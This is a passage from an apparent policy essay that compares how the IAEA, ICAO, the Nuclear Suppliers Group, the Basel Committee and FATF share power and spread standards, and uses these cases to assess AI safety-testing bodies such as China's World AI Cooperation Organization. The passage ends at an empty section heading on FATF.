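The IAEA's members are equal under its Statute, but only 35 sit on the Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. Designated members currently hold 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members to two-year terms under a regional formula. In September 2026 it elected 11, including Angola, Honduras and Malaysia, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026).

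Countries without advanced industries objected to this from the start. During the talks in Washington, India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. In 1969 the United States acknowledged that the Board in effect had 11 permanent members.

African governments had a more immediate complaint. They believed that the negotiators had informally promised them a second elected seat for Africa and the Middle East, but Mayhew found that their candidate lost in 1957. In 1961 the General Conference agreed to enlarge the Board, partly to correct this, but at the same meeting it again failed to elect an African country. Britain then proposed inviting two African states to take part without a vote. Some members called this "second-class membership", but Ghana and Tunisia accepted. The arrangement was a stopgap until the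 larger Board took effect in 1963, when Congo and Morocco won full seats. The associate status that Adan and colleagues proposed for the Network is much the same, and the African case suggests that it works best when everyone knows it is temporary.

China, a powerful newcomer, had a far easier time. In 1984 the Board agreed without discussion to recommend another designated seat so that China could have one. China sat on the Board from that year, although the formal amendment did not take effect until 1990. By 1984, African and Asian members had been asking for more elected seats for seven years.

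In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 members, but it has not taken effect because two-thirds of all member states must accept it. By 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. Between 2017 and 2025 about one country a year accepted the amendment, while the number required rose faster because new states kept joining, so at this pace it will never take effect.

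| | IAEA members | Seats on the Board | Share with a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% |
| December 2025 | 181 | 35 | 19% |

The Board would now need about 60 seats for the same share of member countries to sit on it as in 1973. The United States and other industrial countries have long argued that a bigger Board would find it harder to agree. That is probably true, but these countries would keep their own seats whatever the Board's size.

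Some members cannot stand for election because a candidate has to belong to one of the regional groups, and the groups may refuse to admit a country. Kazakhstan, the world's largest producer of uranium, spent about 30 years trying to join one. It succeeded only after it threatened to run against the Philippines for a seat in 2025. Twelve other members, including Israel, still had no group when Mayhew wrote in September 2026.

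ICAO's Council also favours important countries, but the Assembly elects every member. Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Assembly has elected this new Council for a three-year term* describes three groups of members: states of chief importance in air transport, other states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and further states chosen so that every major region is represented. The Council began with 21 seats and reached 36 in 1990, according to *Perpres Nomor 46 Tahun 2018* (2018), an Indonesian presidential regulation with an attached note on the next enlargement.

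That enlargement, to 40 seats, took almost a decade. Members signed the protocol in October 2016, and ICAO announced that Ecuador had supplied the 128th and final required ratification on 12 June 2026. The number of ratifications required was fixed, whereas the IAEA's changes. On 20 November the Assembly filled the new seats. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026) reported 133 votes each for Ethiopia and Türkiye, 125 for Oman and 110 for Indonesia.

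The full list in Thome (2026), *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*, shows how differently influence can be distributed when members vote. Nine African countries have seats on the Council, as do China and all of the Network's nine member states except Kenya. Russia has no seat because it failed to win enough votes in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and again in 2025. It remains a member of ICAO, with the same duties as before.

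### How experts' drafts become standards

The IAEA's standard for nuclear power plant design, SSR-2/1, shows how the agency's process works. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, IAEA staff and outside experts reviewed the agency's main safety requirements for gaps. They drafted changes and took them to standing committees of specialists nominated by member governments. All member states could then comment, including those without a seat on the Board.

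The drafters revised the text, and the committees approved it. It then went to the Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior national regulators, and to the Board, which approved it in 2015. One addition requires designs that let operators connect portable pumps and generators, because Fukushima's operators had lost their permanent power supply and struggled to improvise. The Board prefers consensus but can decide such questions by a simple majority. Countries without a seat on the Board can object to the wording but have no vote.

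Under the IAEA's Statute, its safety standards apply to the agency's own operations and to projects that use its materials, equipment or services. In other cases, each government decides whether to apply them.

ICAO's standards carry more legal force. A standard usually starts with a panel of experts and then goes to the Air Navigation Commission, whose members are nominated by governments but serve as independent specialists, according to the encyclopedia article *International Civil Aviation Organization*. Governments and international organisations comment on the draft before the Commission recommends a final text to the Council.

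A standard on tracking aircraft went through this process after Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. ICAO called governments and airlines together that May, and a safety conference in February 2015 backed a proposal that airlines track large aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. After member states commented on the draft, the Council adopted it in November 2015, and airlines had until November 2018 to comply. About two-thirds of the flight's passengers were Chinese, and China had a vote on the Council that adopted the standard.

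ICAO's Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard then fails if a majority of all members register their disapproval. Such a majority would be very hard to organise, so the best time to change a standard is while experts are drafting it. Drafting is also the only stage at which outsiders can change the Network's guidance, because they have no formal vote or right to object later.

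### Differences, audits and help

A state that cannot or will not follow an ICAO standard may depart from it, but Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires it to tell ICAO how its practice differs. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its rules to match has 60 days to report the difference. Pilots and other governments can then plan for it. This lets states disagree openly, though many report late or leave gaps.

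Since 1999 ICAO has audited every member's system for supervising aviation safety, rather than relying only on what states report. The auditors ask a long list of questions about laws, inspectors, licences and the handling of accidents. A state's score for "effective implementation" is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. In the early 2020s the world average was between 65% and 70%, and the African average was nearer 60%. Nearly every country had accepted the standards, but on average about a third of what states needed to enforce them was missing or inadequate.

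Countries that do poorly in ICAO's audits can face restrictions from other governments. In 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand had not properly checked the airlines it licensed, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. ICAO publicly flagged the problem that June and removed the flag only in October 2017, after Thailand had rechecked its airlines. ICAO had no power to ground airlines, but its finding gave other governments a reason to limit Thai airlines' access to their airports.

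The IAEA has no compulsory safety audit of this kind. Its experts review a country's reactors or regulator when the government invites them. Its compulsory inspections instead check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. IAEA (2025) reported that in 2024 the agency made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities and applied its safeguards in 190 states. That is more states than it has members, because a country can accept inspections without joining.

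Both bodies help members that lack money or staff. The IAEA's Statute requires it to consider the needs of "under-developed areas", and members may ask it for equipment, materials and experts. Members that receive this help must apply the IAEA's safety standards, so aid is one way the standards spread. But much of the money comes from voluntary contributions, so poorer members depend on what richer ones decide to give.

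ICAO trains inspectors and sends specialists under its No Country Left Behind programme. It has also encouraged neighbours to pool their staff. Since 2007, Kenya and other East African countries have shared a safety oversight agency, based in Entebbe, Uganda, so that no country has to employ a full set of experts itself. This approach would suit AI testing well, because specialists in Nairobi, Kampala and Dar es Salaam could share the work of checking models in Kiswahili, and one regional team would cost much less than an institute in every capital.

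### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Joining ICAO helps a country's airlines fly abroad. An airline needs permission to land in another country, and the Chicago Convention obliges members to recognise one another's licences and airworthiness certificates if they meet the minimum standards. Other countries may refuse aircraft from a country that ignores those standards. The Soviet Union probably joined more because Aeroflot flew abroad than because of any argument about inclusion.

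A Chinese AI developer faces no such checkpoint. Once Moonshot has published the weights of a Kimi model, a company in Nairobi can download them whether or not China belongs to the Network. Governments can block an online service or refuse to buy it, but they cannot easily stop people from downloading published weights. If large customers and regulators began to demand tests that followed the Network's methods, Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to want their government to join, much as they would if they sold aircraft.

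Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because the material they track is hard to make, can be measured, and can't be removed from a building without reducing the amount left there. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. Operators declare how much material they have, and inspectors weigh samples, attach seals and install cameras to check that none is missing.

AI models are harder to track than nuclear material because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and the copies can spread widely within hours. A future agreement might instead track advanced chips, which are easier to count, and large data centres, which are hard to hide. But inspectors who knew how many chips a company owned would still not know what it was running on them. Test results are also harder to compare between countries than measurements of plutonium's mass,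 because a model's scores vary with the test set-up.

The IAEA could also avoid the most sensitive subject. In China, it inspects civil facilities that the government has offered for inspection, not weapons. Nuclear safety experts can discuss cooling pumps without learning how to build a warhead. Harmless uses are much harder to separate from dangerous ones in frontier AI, because the same model may write a company's software and find a way into an enemy's network.

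AI models also improve faster than ICAO and the IAEA have revised their standards. ICAO took 20 months to adopt its tracking standard after an accident that drew worldwide attention, and airlines had three more years to comply. The IAEA needed about four years to revise its reactor requirements after Fukushima. In 2026, OpenAI took only months to go from a model that always failed the British institute's Zero Energy test to one that always passed. A detailed standard for such tests could be out of date before a body that includes almost every country had finished collecting comments on it. Principles such as stating a test's aims in advance would last much longer.

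Members of large organizations do not always agree. In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference adopted none of its five customary resolutions, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). RIA Novosti is a Russian state agency, and its report relied on Russia's mission in Vienna. The IAEA's technical work continues when resolutions fail, but a new AI body would have no such work to continue.

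AI does give governments one of the same incentives to cooperate, which is fear of accidents in other countries. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. Within five months, despite the Cold War, states had negotiated a convention at the IAEA requiring early warning of such accidents, because any of them could be downwind of the next one. AI-driven cyberattacks also cross borders, so there is more reason to expect cooperation on AI incidents than on testing in general.

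### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The IAEA's near-universal membership has not removed the need for smaller groups in nuclear affairs. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, the main nuclear exporters began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments and decides by consensus.

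The first seven members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They needed a small group because a larger one would have included the countries whose purchases they wanted to control. But they needed every major supplier, since a buyer refused by six could have gone to the seventh. The group therefore included both superpowers, although they agreed on little else at the time. China, then a minor exporter, joined in 2004.

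The group works alongside the IAEA, which circulates the group's guidelines to all IAEA members and carries out the inspections that the guidelines require of most buyers. A similar division of work might suit AI. The Network, or a few of its members, could keep the most dangerous test results private while a wider body worked on definitions and ordinary methods. However, this arrangement depends on the wider body existing and on the smaller group including the countries that could undermine it. AI has no such wider body, and a group of testers without China leaves out a country whose companies publish some of the most capable open models.

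Countries can follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules without being members. India promised to do so, and in 2008 the group agreed to let its members sell India civil nuclear technology even though India had not signed the NPT. India still had no say in the group's rules. It applied for membership in 2016, and China has led the opposition to admitting it ever since.

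## The World AI Cooperation Organization led by China

China, which is not in the Network, has proposed a wider body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, and any state may join. By November 2026 the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. No G7 country signed the agreement at the founding, so WAICO does not include the United States.

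### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The government did not release details of WAICO's charter at the time. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

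President Xi Jinping continued the campaign at the APEC summit that November (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). In June 2026 the government held a press conference on its ideas for global governance, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described WAICO as a response to "the call of the Global South".

On 16 July, the day before the 2026 conference opened, 29 countries signed the agreement. Laos and Pakistan sent their foreign ministers, and Russia sent a senior official from the president's office. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments therefore seem to have sent representatives to the conference without signing the agreement.

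Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July and the other seven countries followed the next day, the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, but the other six countries signed through diplomats already posted to China. Signing took little effort, so a signature alone is weak evidence of how much a government cares about WAICO.

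In November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of 38 founding members. Mchunu (2026) reported his remarks in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* but did not name the 38th country. Chinese officials now evidently also count countries that signed after the ceremony as founders.

### Signed, but probably not yet in force

A government that signs a treaty accepts its text and signals that it intends to join. It normally becomes bound only when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty itself usually takes effect only when enough states have ratified it. The IAEA's Statute took about nine months to go from signature to entry into force, and ICAO's founding convention took more than two years.

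China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. The decision, which Beijing Daily (2026) printed in full, is a single sentence. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to approve the agreement. It was not yet in force, unless a single ratification is enough, which would be unusual.

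Official Chinese accounts have been inconsistent about whether the signing established WAICO. The day after the signing, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) treated WAICO as an existing body. Two days later, Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) called the signing an important step and a legal basis for formally establishing the organisation. The second account is more careful and fits better with the later ratification in November.

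The next ratifications will be a better measure of WAICO's support than the signatures were. Brazil's congress, for example, has to approve treaties that create serious commitments, which can take years. Parliaments may also ask what membership will cost, a question that ambassadors did not have to settle when they signed in Beijing.

### Who may join and who decides

Any state may join, according to a summary of the agreement that SESEC published in August 2026. The IAEA, by contrast, requires a vote by existing members. "Any state" surely excludes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, because Beijing regards it as part of China. The EU is a full member of the Network, but it could apparently take part only as an observer because it is not a state.

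A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also create working groups and other subsidiary bodies, which would probably do any technical work. SESEC does not report whether every member has a seat on the Council. This matters because international organizations don't always give every member a seat on their governing bodies. Most of the IAEA's members, for example, have no seat on its Board.

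The voting rule matters just as much. Xinhua's Chinese-language report confirms that the agreement contains decision-making procedures but describes only the principles behind them, such as sovereign equality and consultation. These principles could fit either consensus or one vote per country. Under consensus, any member could block a decision, including China and small states such as Lesotho. With one vote per country and a simple majority, China could be outvoted. African and Latin American countries make up 18 of the 37 signatories on SESEC's list, one short of a majority.

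It is also unclear who will fund WAICO. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, wrote in August that little was known about its funding or how it would work (*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, CEIAS, 2026). One Chinese research institute expects a special fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, but the report gives no amount.

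China hosts WAICO and has by far the largest economy among the signatories, so it will presumably pay a large share of the budget. WAICO is legally independent, but a Shanghai secretariat funded mainly with Chinese money would find it hard to publish unfavorable test results for a Chinese model. A published scale of contributions that spreads the cost across members would help.

The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The United States could attend without joining, if it asked and the Council agreed. SESEC's summary does not mention observer status for companies, universities or campaign groups. Adan and colleagues wanted the Network to let companies and universities observe. If WAICO gives companies no role, a developer such as Moonshot might have to work through the Chinese government even on technical questions that it understands much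 better than officials do.

### What WAICO may do about technical standards

A day after the signing, RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) listed harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. The list also includes making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The RCC is a Russian-led organisation of communications authorities, mostly from former Soviet countries, six of which signed the agreement. SESEC instead lists three priorities: training and other help for developing countries, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support for the UN.

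The two lists probably differ because the RCC was describing what WAICO may do, while SESEC was describing what it plans to do first. A treaty can give an organisation a power that is not among its early priorities. Xinhua's Chinese report contains the same three priorities as SESEC's summary, but presents them as WAICO's future work, which Xinhua's reporter had learned about from unnamed officials or organisers. It mentions the organisation's functions separately, as one of the subjects the agreement covers.

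Neither the RCC nor SESEC quotes a clause on standards, so the RCC's list is good evidence that WAICO has some role in standards, but not of how strong that role is. *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules, lists the agreement under "design and testing standards". This supports the RCC's account only a little, because a database has to put every treaty under some heading.

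| Account | What it describes | Place of standards |
|---|---|---|
| Ma Zhaoxu in July 2025, in Outlook Business | First tasks of the proposed body | Technical and ethical guidelines come first |
| RCC, July 2026 | Main functions | Harmonising standards comes first |
| Xinhua, July 2026 | Future work | Not named, but includes policy consensus and sharing best practice |
| SESEC, August 2026 | Work priorities | Not named |
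| Guo Jiakun in November 2026, in Mchunu | What China will promote | Not named; practical cooperation and training come first |

Since 2025, Chinese officials have talked less about technical rules and more about practical help, possibly because they have learned that training and technology attract more signatures than guidelines do. But Xinhua's version of the second priority includes building policy consensus and sharing best practice, and the Network's first major publication was also a best-practice document. WAICO could produce something similar without calling it a standard.

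"Harmonising" can also mean different things, such as accepting each other's classifications of AI models or writing a common one. If Indonesia treated a model as high-risk when a hospital used it, while Kazakhstan looked at the computing power used to train it, a company selling in both countries would otherwise have to meet two tests. According to China Policy, the Chinese institute that expects a special fund also expects WAICO to coordinate rules on classifying models by risk and on making algorithms transparent. The institute's forecast goes further than anything the Chinese government has said about the treaty.

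WAICO is unlikely to make such rules compulsory any time soon, so any early text would be voluntary, like the Network's technical guidance. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, joining would not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some limits, but the promise was clearly meant to reassure governments that also deal with Washington.

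SESEC points out that most of the signatories have limited technical capability, so Chinese specialists would probably write many of the first drafts of any voluntary guidance. China has many such specialists, including those in CnAISDA's member laboratories. Smaller members would have to pay for their own experts if they wanted to do more than comment.

### The first months

WAICO had not yet settled its leadership when SESEC wrote in August. In November, Guo said China would work to get the organisation physically up and running and welcomed more members. By then, WAICO was known to have a signed agreement, a growing list of signatories, one ratification and a set of plans. Nobody appears to have announced a test, a standard or a training course in WAICO's own name.

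Few international organisations would have achieved much after four months, especially before their founding treaty took effect. China has meanwhile made offers in its own name. Blablová reports that Xi promised AI training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions, and an AI weather-warning system. Fudan University in Shanghai launched a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South during the July conference, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*.

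The weather system is probably the easiest of these offers to judge. Mozambique, a signatory, has frequent cyclones and would benefit from earlier warnings, whoever supplied them. The value of the training will depend on what it covers. A course on building chatbots could help a ministry improve its services, but it would not prepare anyone to check a developer's safety claims. Cai and Guan put the ability to evaluate models first among developing countries' needs, so a serious training programme would also have to cover testing.

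Blablová thinks WAICO mostly looks like a container for things China already does with individual countries, and the record so far supports her. WAICO could still be useful, because 38 governments could compare what China has offered each of them and ask for better terms together. They can do this only if WAICO publishes the offers or its members share them.

### Did the Global South ask for it?

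Xi told the conference on 17 July that WAICO was a major move to answer the call of the Global South. The Global South did have complaints, such as India's about the concentration of AI resources. In July, ten African countries signed on the first day, while the Network has one African member.

African governments are much less united behind WAICO than Xi's phrase suggests. Thirteen of Africa's 54 countries had signed, counting the three that did so two weeks later. Nigeria and Egypt had not signed, and neither had India. Many developing countries want more say and better access to technology, but most had not decided that a Chinese-led organisation was the way to get them.

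Members have given fairly general reasons for joining. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry said membership reflected the country's "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. The ministry repeated WAICO's official aims but named no project, funding or type of technology that Ethiopia expected to receive. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan was more enthusiastic and thought WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI.

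UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi had proposed in 2023. WAICO is not a UN body, though it promises to support the UN's work.

Guterres also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Xinhua quoted this as praise for WAICO, and it fits WAICO's admission rule better than the Network's practice. But WAICO does not yet meet that standard either. Most nations had not joined, including the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, and an invitation to join has limited value if China has already set the agenda.

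It is hard to tell how much influence the other signatories had over the agreement, because the official accounts of the signing do not identify who drafted it. The eight countries that signed at the end of July accepted a text that 29 others had already signed. Most of the IAEA's founding members also accepted a text written by others, but the rival superpowers had both helped to write the IAEA's.

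### State control of information

In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster, who leads work on China at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, warns that WAICO could make China's approach to AI seem normal even if it never replaces older organisations. He argues that it can bring governments together, train their officials and set technical standards, and that those governments can then promote the same ideas in more influential forums.

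Caster worries most about cyber sovereignty, the idea that each state should decide how digital technology is run within its borders. China presents this as a defence of national independence. Caster says that in practice it means accepting state control of information and treating authoritarian technology as a legitimate alternative to rights-based systems.

Some evidence supports him. SESEC notes that the WAICO agreement stresses respect for national sovereignty. China's main domestic standard on generative AI also treats breaches of "core socialist values" as a safety risk. If WAICO members modelled a common classification on that standard, a chatbot that criticised a government could fail a safety test. A country with strong courts and a free press might remove such a category, but other signatories would probably welcome it.

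Caster also argues that China prefers forums where governments decide over those that also include companies, engineers and campaigners. WAICO fits this preference, at least on paper. Its known observer rule covers only governments and their organisations, and one of its priorities is to carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact, whose more government-centred parts Caster says China favours.

But respect for sovereignty does not require censorship. Brazil could use the same principle to impose strict privacy rules on a Chinese model, and Senegal could use it to insist on testing in Wolof. WAICO has not yet asked members to control information in anything it has published, so Caster's argument rests on China's record elsewhere. He calls China's leadership of AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" for now. His warning is a good reason to read WAICO's first training materials and standards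 closely, but there is not yet enough evidence to predict their contents.

### Norms that spread with Chinese models

Blablová thinks norms and standards might spread more through infrastructure and the use of Chinese models than through documents, so it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and have permissive licences, so governments and companies can adopt them without negotiating with anybody.

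Suppose Mozambique's health ministry wants a chatbot in Portuguese and chooses a Chinese model because it is free. The developer has already decided which questions the model should refuse and which risks to test for. Local engineers learn the developer's tools, and the ministry may ask for compatible systems in its next purchase. After a few years, many of the ministry's practices could follow Chinese ones, although Mozambique never agreed to adopt a Chinese standard.

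The first part of this argument is well supported. Chinese open-weight models have been adopted quickly, even by American businesses. CAISI also found Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers, which suggests that a model can spread some of its home country's political views abroad.

The link between using a Chinese model and adopting China's rules is much weaker. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model, change what it refuses and run it on their own computers. A ministry therefore has more control over an open-weight model than over a closed American service, whose provider can change the rules at short notice. American companies have used Chinese models, but the US government has not adopted China's approach to regulating AI. Models are most likely to spread norms where users lack the staff to modify the models, which is common in poorer countries.

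None of this requires WAICO, because non-members can download the same models, but WAICO could speed it up by connecting suppliers with ministries and training the people who install the systems. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real variety or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

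American policy may also make China's offer more attractive. Blablová points to the brief period in 2026 when foreigners needed an American export licence to use some of Anthropic's models, and to US government reviews of frontier models before release. A health ministry that has lost access to a model will see the appeal of having weights that nobody can withdraw.

The economist Alicia García Herrero, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, doubts that the supply of free models is secure. She agrees that China is trying to make open-weight systems the global default, but notes that a developer can hardly charge much for a model that anyone can run. Fierce competition has reduced profits across China's AI industry. If investors or the state stop covering the cost, Chinese companies may keep their best models closed, and WAICO would lose part of its appeal.

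WAICO could also improve the models its members use. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards than comparable Western ones, as CAISI found with DeepSeek. One small ministry is unlikely to get a developer to fix this, but a Council representing dozens of countries that use Chinese models would have a much better chance, particularly if Beijing wanted its new organisation to look serious about safety.

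### A universal body or a second bloc

WAICO is more open than the Network, but its 38 founding members make up only about a fifth of the UN's membership. According to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, the first 37 members account for nearly half of the world's population. Standard population figures suggest the share is about 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

The list looks politically lopsided. Only five of the G20's 19 national members signed: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. No EU country is on SESEC's list, though EU candidates Serbia and Georgia are. The list also includes nine of the ten 2025 members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia, with India the only one missing.

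However, many of the signatories are not consistent allies of China. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa pursue independent foreign policies, Vietnam has territorial disputes with Beijing, and Kenya also belongs to the Network. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have also taken part in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which works under the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. SESEC sees WAICO as that partnership's counterpart for developing countries, but countries can evidently take part in both.

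On this evidence, WAICO is best understood as an open organisation with a Chinese-led core. It is not a near-universal body, and it is too early to call it a bloc in the technical sense, because it has no standard that its members use in place of another. It could move towards either. If India, Nigeria or a few European countries joined, or if the United States sent observers, China would find it harder to treat the organisation as its own. If only China's closer partners ratify, the open admission rule will make little practical difference.

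American officials have some influence over this outcome. If Washington pressed its partners to stay away, as it did with limited success when China launched a development bank in 2015, it would help turn WAICO into the bloc it feared. Sending American observers also carries a risk, because their presence would give a Chinese-led body more prestige. China Policy reports that even the Chinese institute that describes two rival approaches to AI thinks cooperation is possible on civilian technical standards and on models that could help people build biological weapons. Once WAICO's members have set up its working groups, those groups could discuss either subject with outsiders.

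## Rules made by a few countries in banking, money laundering and colour television

Neither the Network nor WAICO can order a government to follow its advice. Two small groups of mostly rich countries also lacked that power when they made rules on banking and money laundering, yet most of the world adopted them. A body with members from both sides of the Cold War tried to agree on one colour television system but ended up with three.

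### Twelve countries and the 8% rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors, and is hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, set it up at the end of 1974 after the West German bank Herstatt failed and disrupted currency markets. Twelve countries took part. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Committee has no formal authority over national supervisors and that its conclusions have no legal force.

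In the early 1980s several Latin American governments could not repay their foreign debts, and supervisors worried that the big international banks had too little capital to absorb the losses. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which a bank does not have to pay back. A country that acted alone in requiring more capital would have put its banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. In July 1988 the Group of Ten governors therefore approved a common minimum, the Basel Capital Accord, which banks had to meet by the end of 1992.

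Under the Accord, a bank's capital had to equal at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A supervisor multiplied each asset by a percentage that stood for its risk and added up the results. A simple bank with $100 million in assets might look like this:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | $20 million | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $30 million | 50% | $15 million |
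| Loans to companies | $50 million | 100% | $50 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $65 million |

The bank needs 8% of $65 million, or $5.2 million, in capital. If it sold the government bonds and lent the money to companies instead, it would need $6.8 million.

The weights were crude and, as *International banking regulation* notes, depended on only three criteria. One was whether the borrower came from one of the mostly rich countries in the OECD. A dollar loan to the government of Turkey, an OECD member, required no capital, while the same loan to the government of Singapore carried a 100% weight. Loans to banks outside the OECD had a 20% weight if they lasted a year or less and 100% if they lasted longer. This made short-term lending to countries such as Thailand cheaper for foreign banks, which did not renew many of those loans when the Asian financial crisis began in 1997. The Accord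 was hardly the main cause of the crisis, but Thailand was not among the twelve countries that chose the weights.

### How the rule spread

The Accord reached "virtually all countries with active international banks", according to the BIS, usually estimated at more than 100. China's 1995 law on commercial banks set an 8% minimum capital ratio, 14 years before China joined the Committee.

Much of the pressure came from the countries where banks most wanted to do business. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a joint proposal on capital. They controlled access to New York and London, where foreign banks could expect to face the same test. Japan, whose banks were expanding quickly abroad, agreed to common rules later that year. The other members could then accept a standard they had helped to shape or have one imposed on them by the countries with the three largest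 financial centres.

The Committee later extended this pressure to non-members. In 1992 it adopted minimum standards for supervising international banks, which allowed a host country to restrict a foreign bank, or refuse it a branch, if supervision in its home country was inadequate. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee and Its Membership*, supervisors elsewhere were "invited to endorse" the standards. A government could decline, but its banks might then have trouble opening branches in London. From the late 1990s the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also assessed countries against the Committee's principles, which mattered to any government that needed a loan.

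Governments also had reasons besides pressure to adopt the rule. A country writing its first modern banking law could copy a tested formula, and investors found the 8% figure easy to compare. It is hard to say how many would have adopted the rule without the pressure, but probably fewer would have done so as quickly.

The Committee consulted supervisors from outside the Group of Ten before it gave them seats. They helped write a 1996 report on cross-border banking, which supervisors from 140 countries endorsed, and helped draft the 25 core principles published the following year. The main enlargement came only in 2009, after a financial crisis that had begun in the rich countries, and the new members included China, India, Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa. These six were members when the Committee agreed Basel III, the stricter rules that followed the crisis, but they had spent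 about two decades under rules that others had written. The Committee now has 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, and South Africa is still its only African member.

### The Financial Action Task Force

In 1989 the leaders of the G7, the seven largest rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering. LatestLaws lists its original members as the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries. Within a year the group had written 40 recommendations, such as checking customers' identities, reporting suspicious payments and seizing criminals' money. Members later added rules against financing terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

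Few countries have a full seat at FATF. According to an older FATF brochure, 38 members oversaw the evaluation of 205 jurisdictions that had committed to the standards. The rest take part mainly through regional bodies, of which FATF (2019) counted nine. These bodies train officials, organise reviews and send delegates to FATF's main meetings. Kenya belongs to the one for eastern and southern Africa, so it can comment on a proposed rule but has no seat of its own when the members decide.

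Officials from other countries carry out the reviews. They compare a country's laws with each of the 40 recommendations, then visit to question police, prosecutors, supervisors and banks and judge whether the system works in practice. The government can dispute the draft report before the regional body or FATF's members adopt the final version. According to Mongolia's Financial Intelligence Unit, reviewers now use a method that FATF updated in 2024.

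A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve. If it does not, the members may put it on one of the public lists they issue each February, June and October, according to *FATF*, a page by Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI. The "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses under an agreed plan. The shorter "black list" names those against which FATF calls for countermeasures or extra checks.

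FATF cannot fine anyone, so its lists work mainly through banks. According to an encyclopedia entry carried by EPFL, a Swiss university, banks move money and services away from a listed country, whose businesses then press their government to pass the laws FATF wants. A bank in Frankfurt may not care about the list's politics, but it does not want to explain to its supervisor why it ignored a public warning.

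### From the list to a seat

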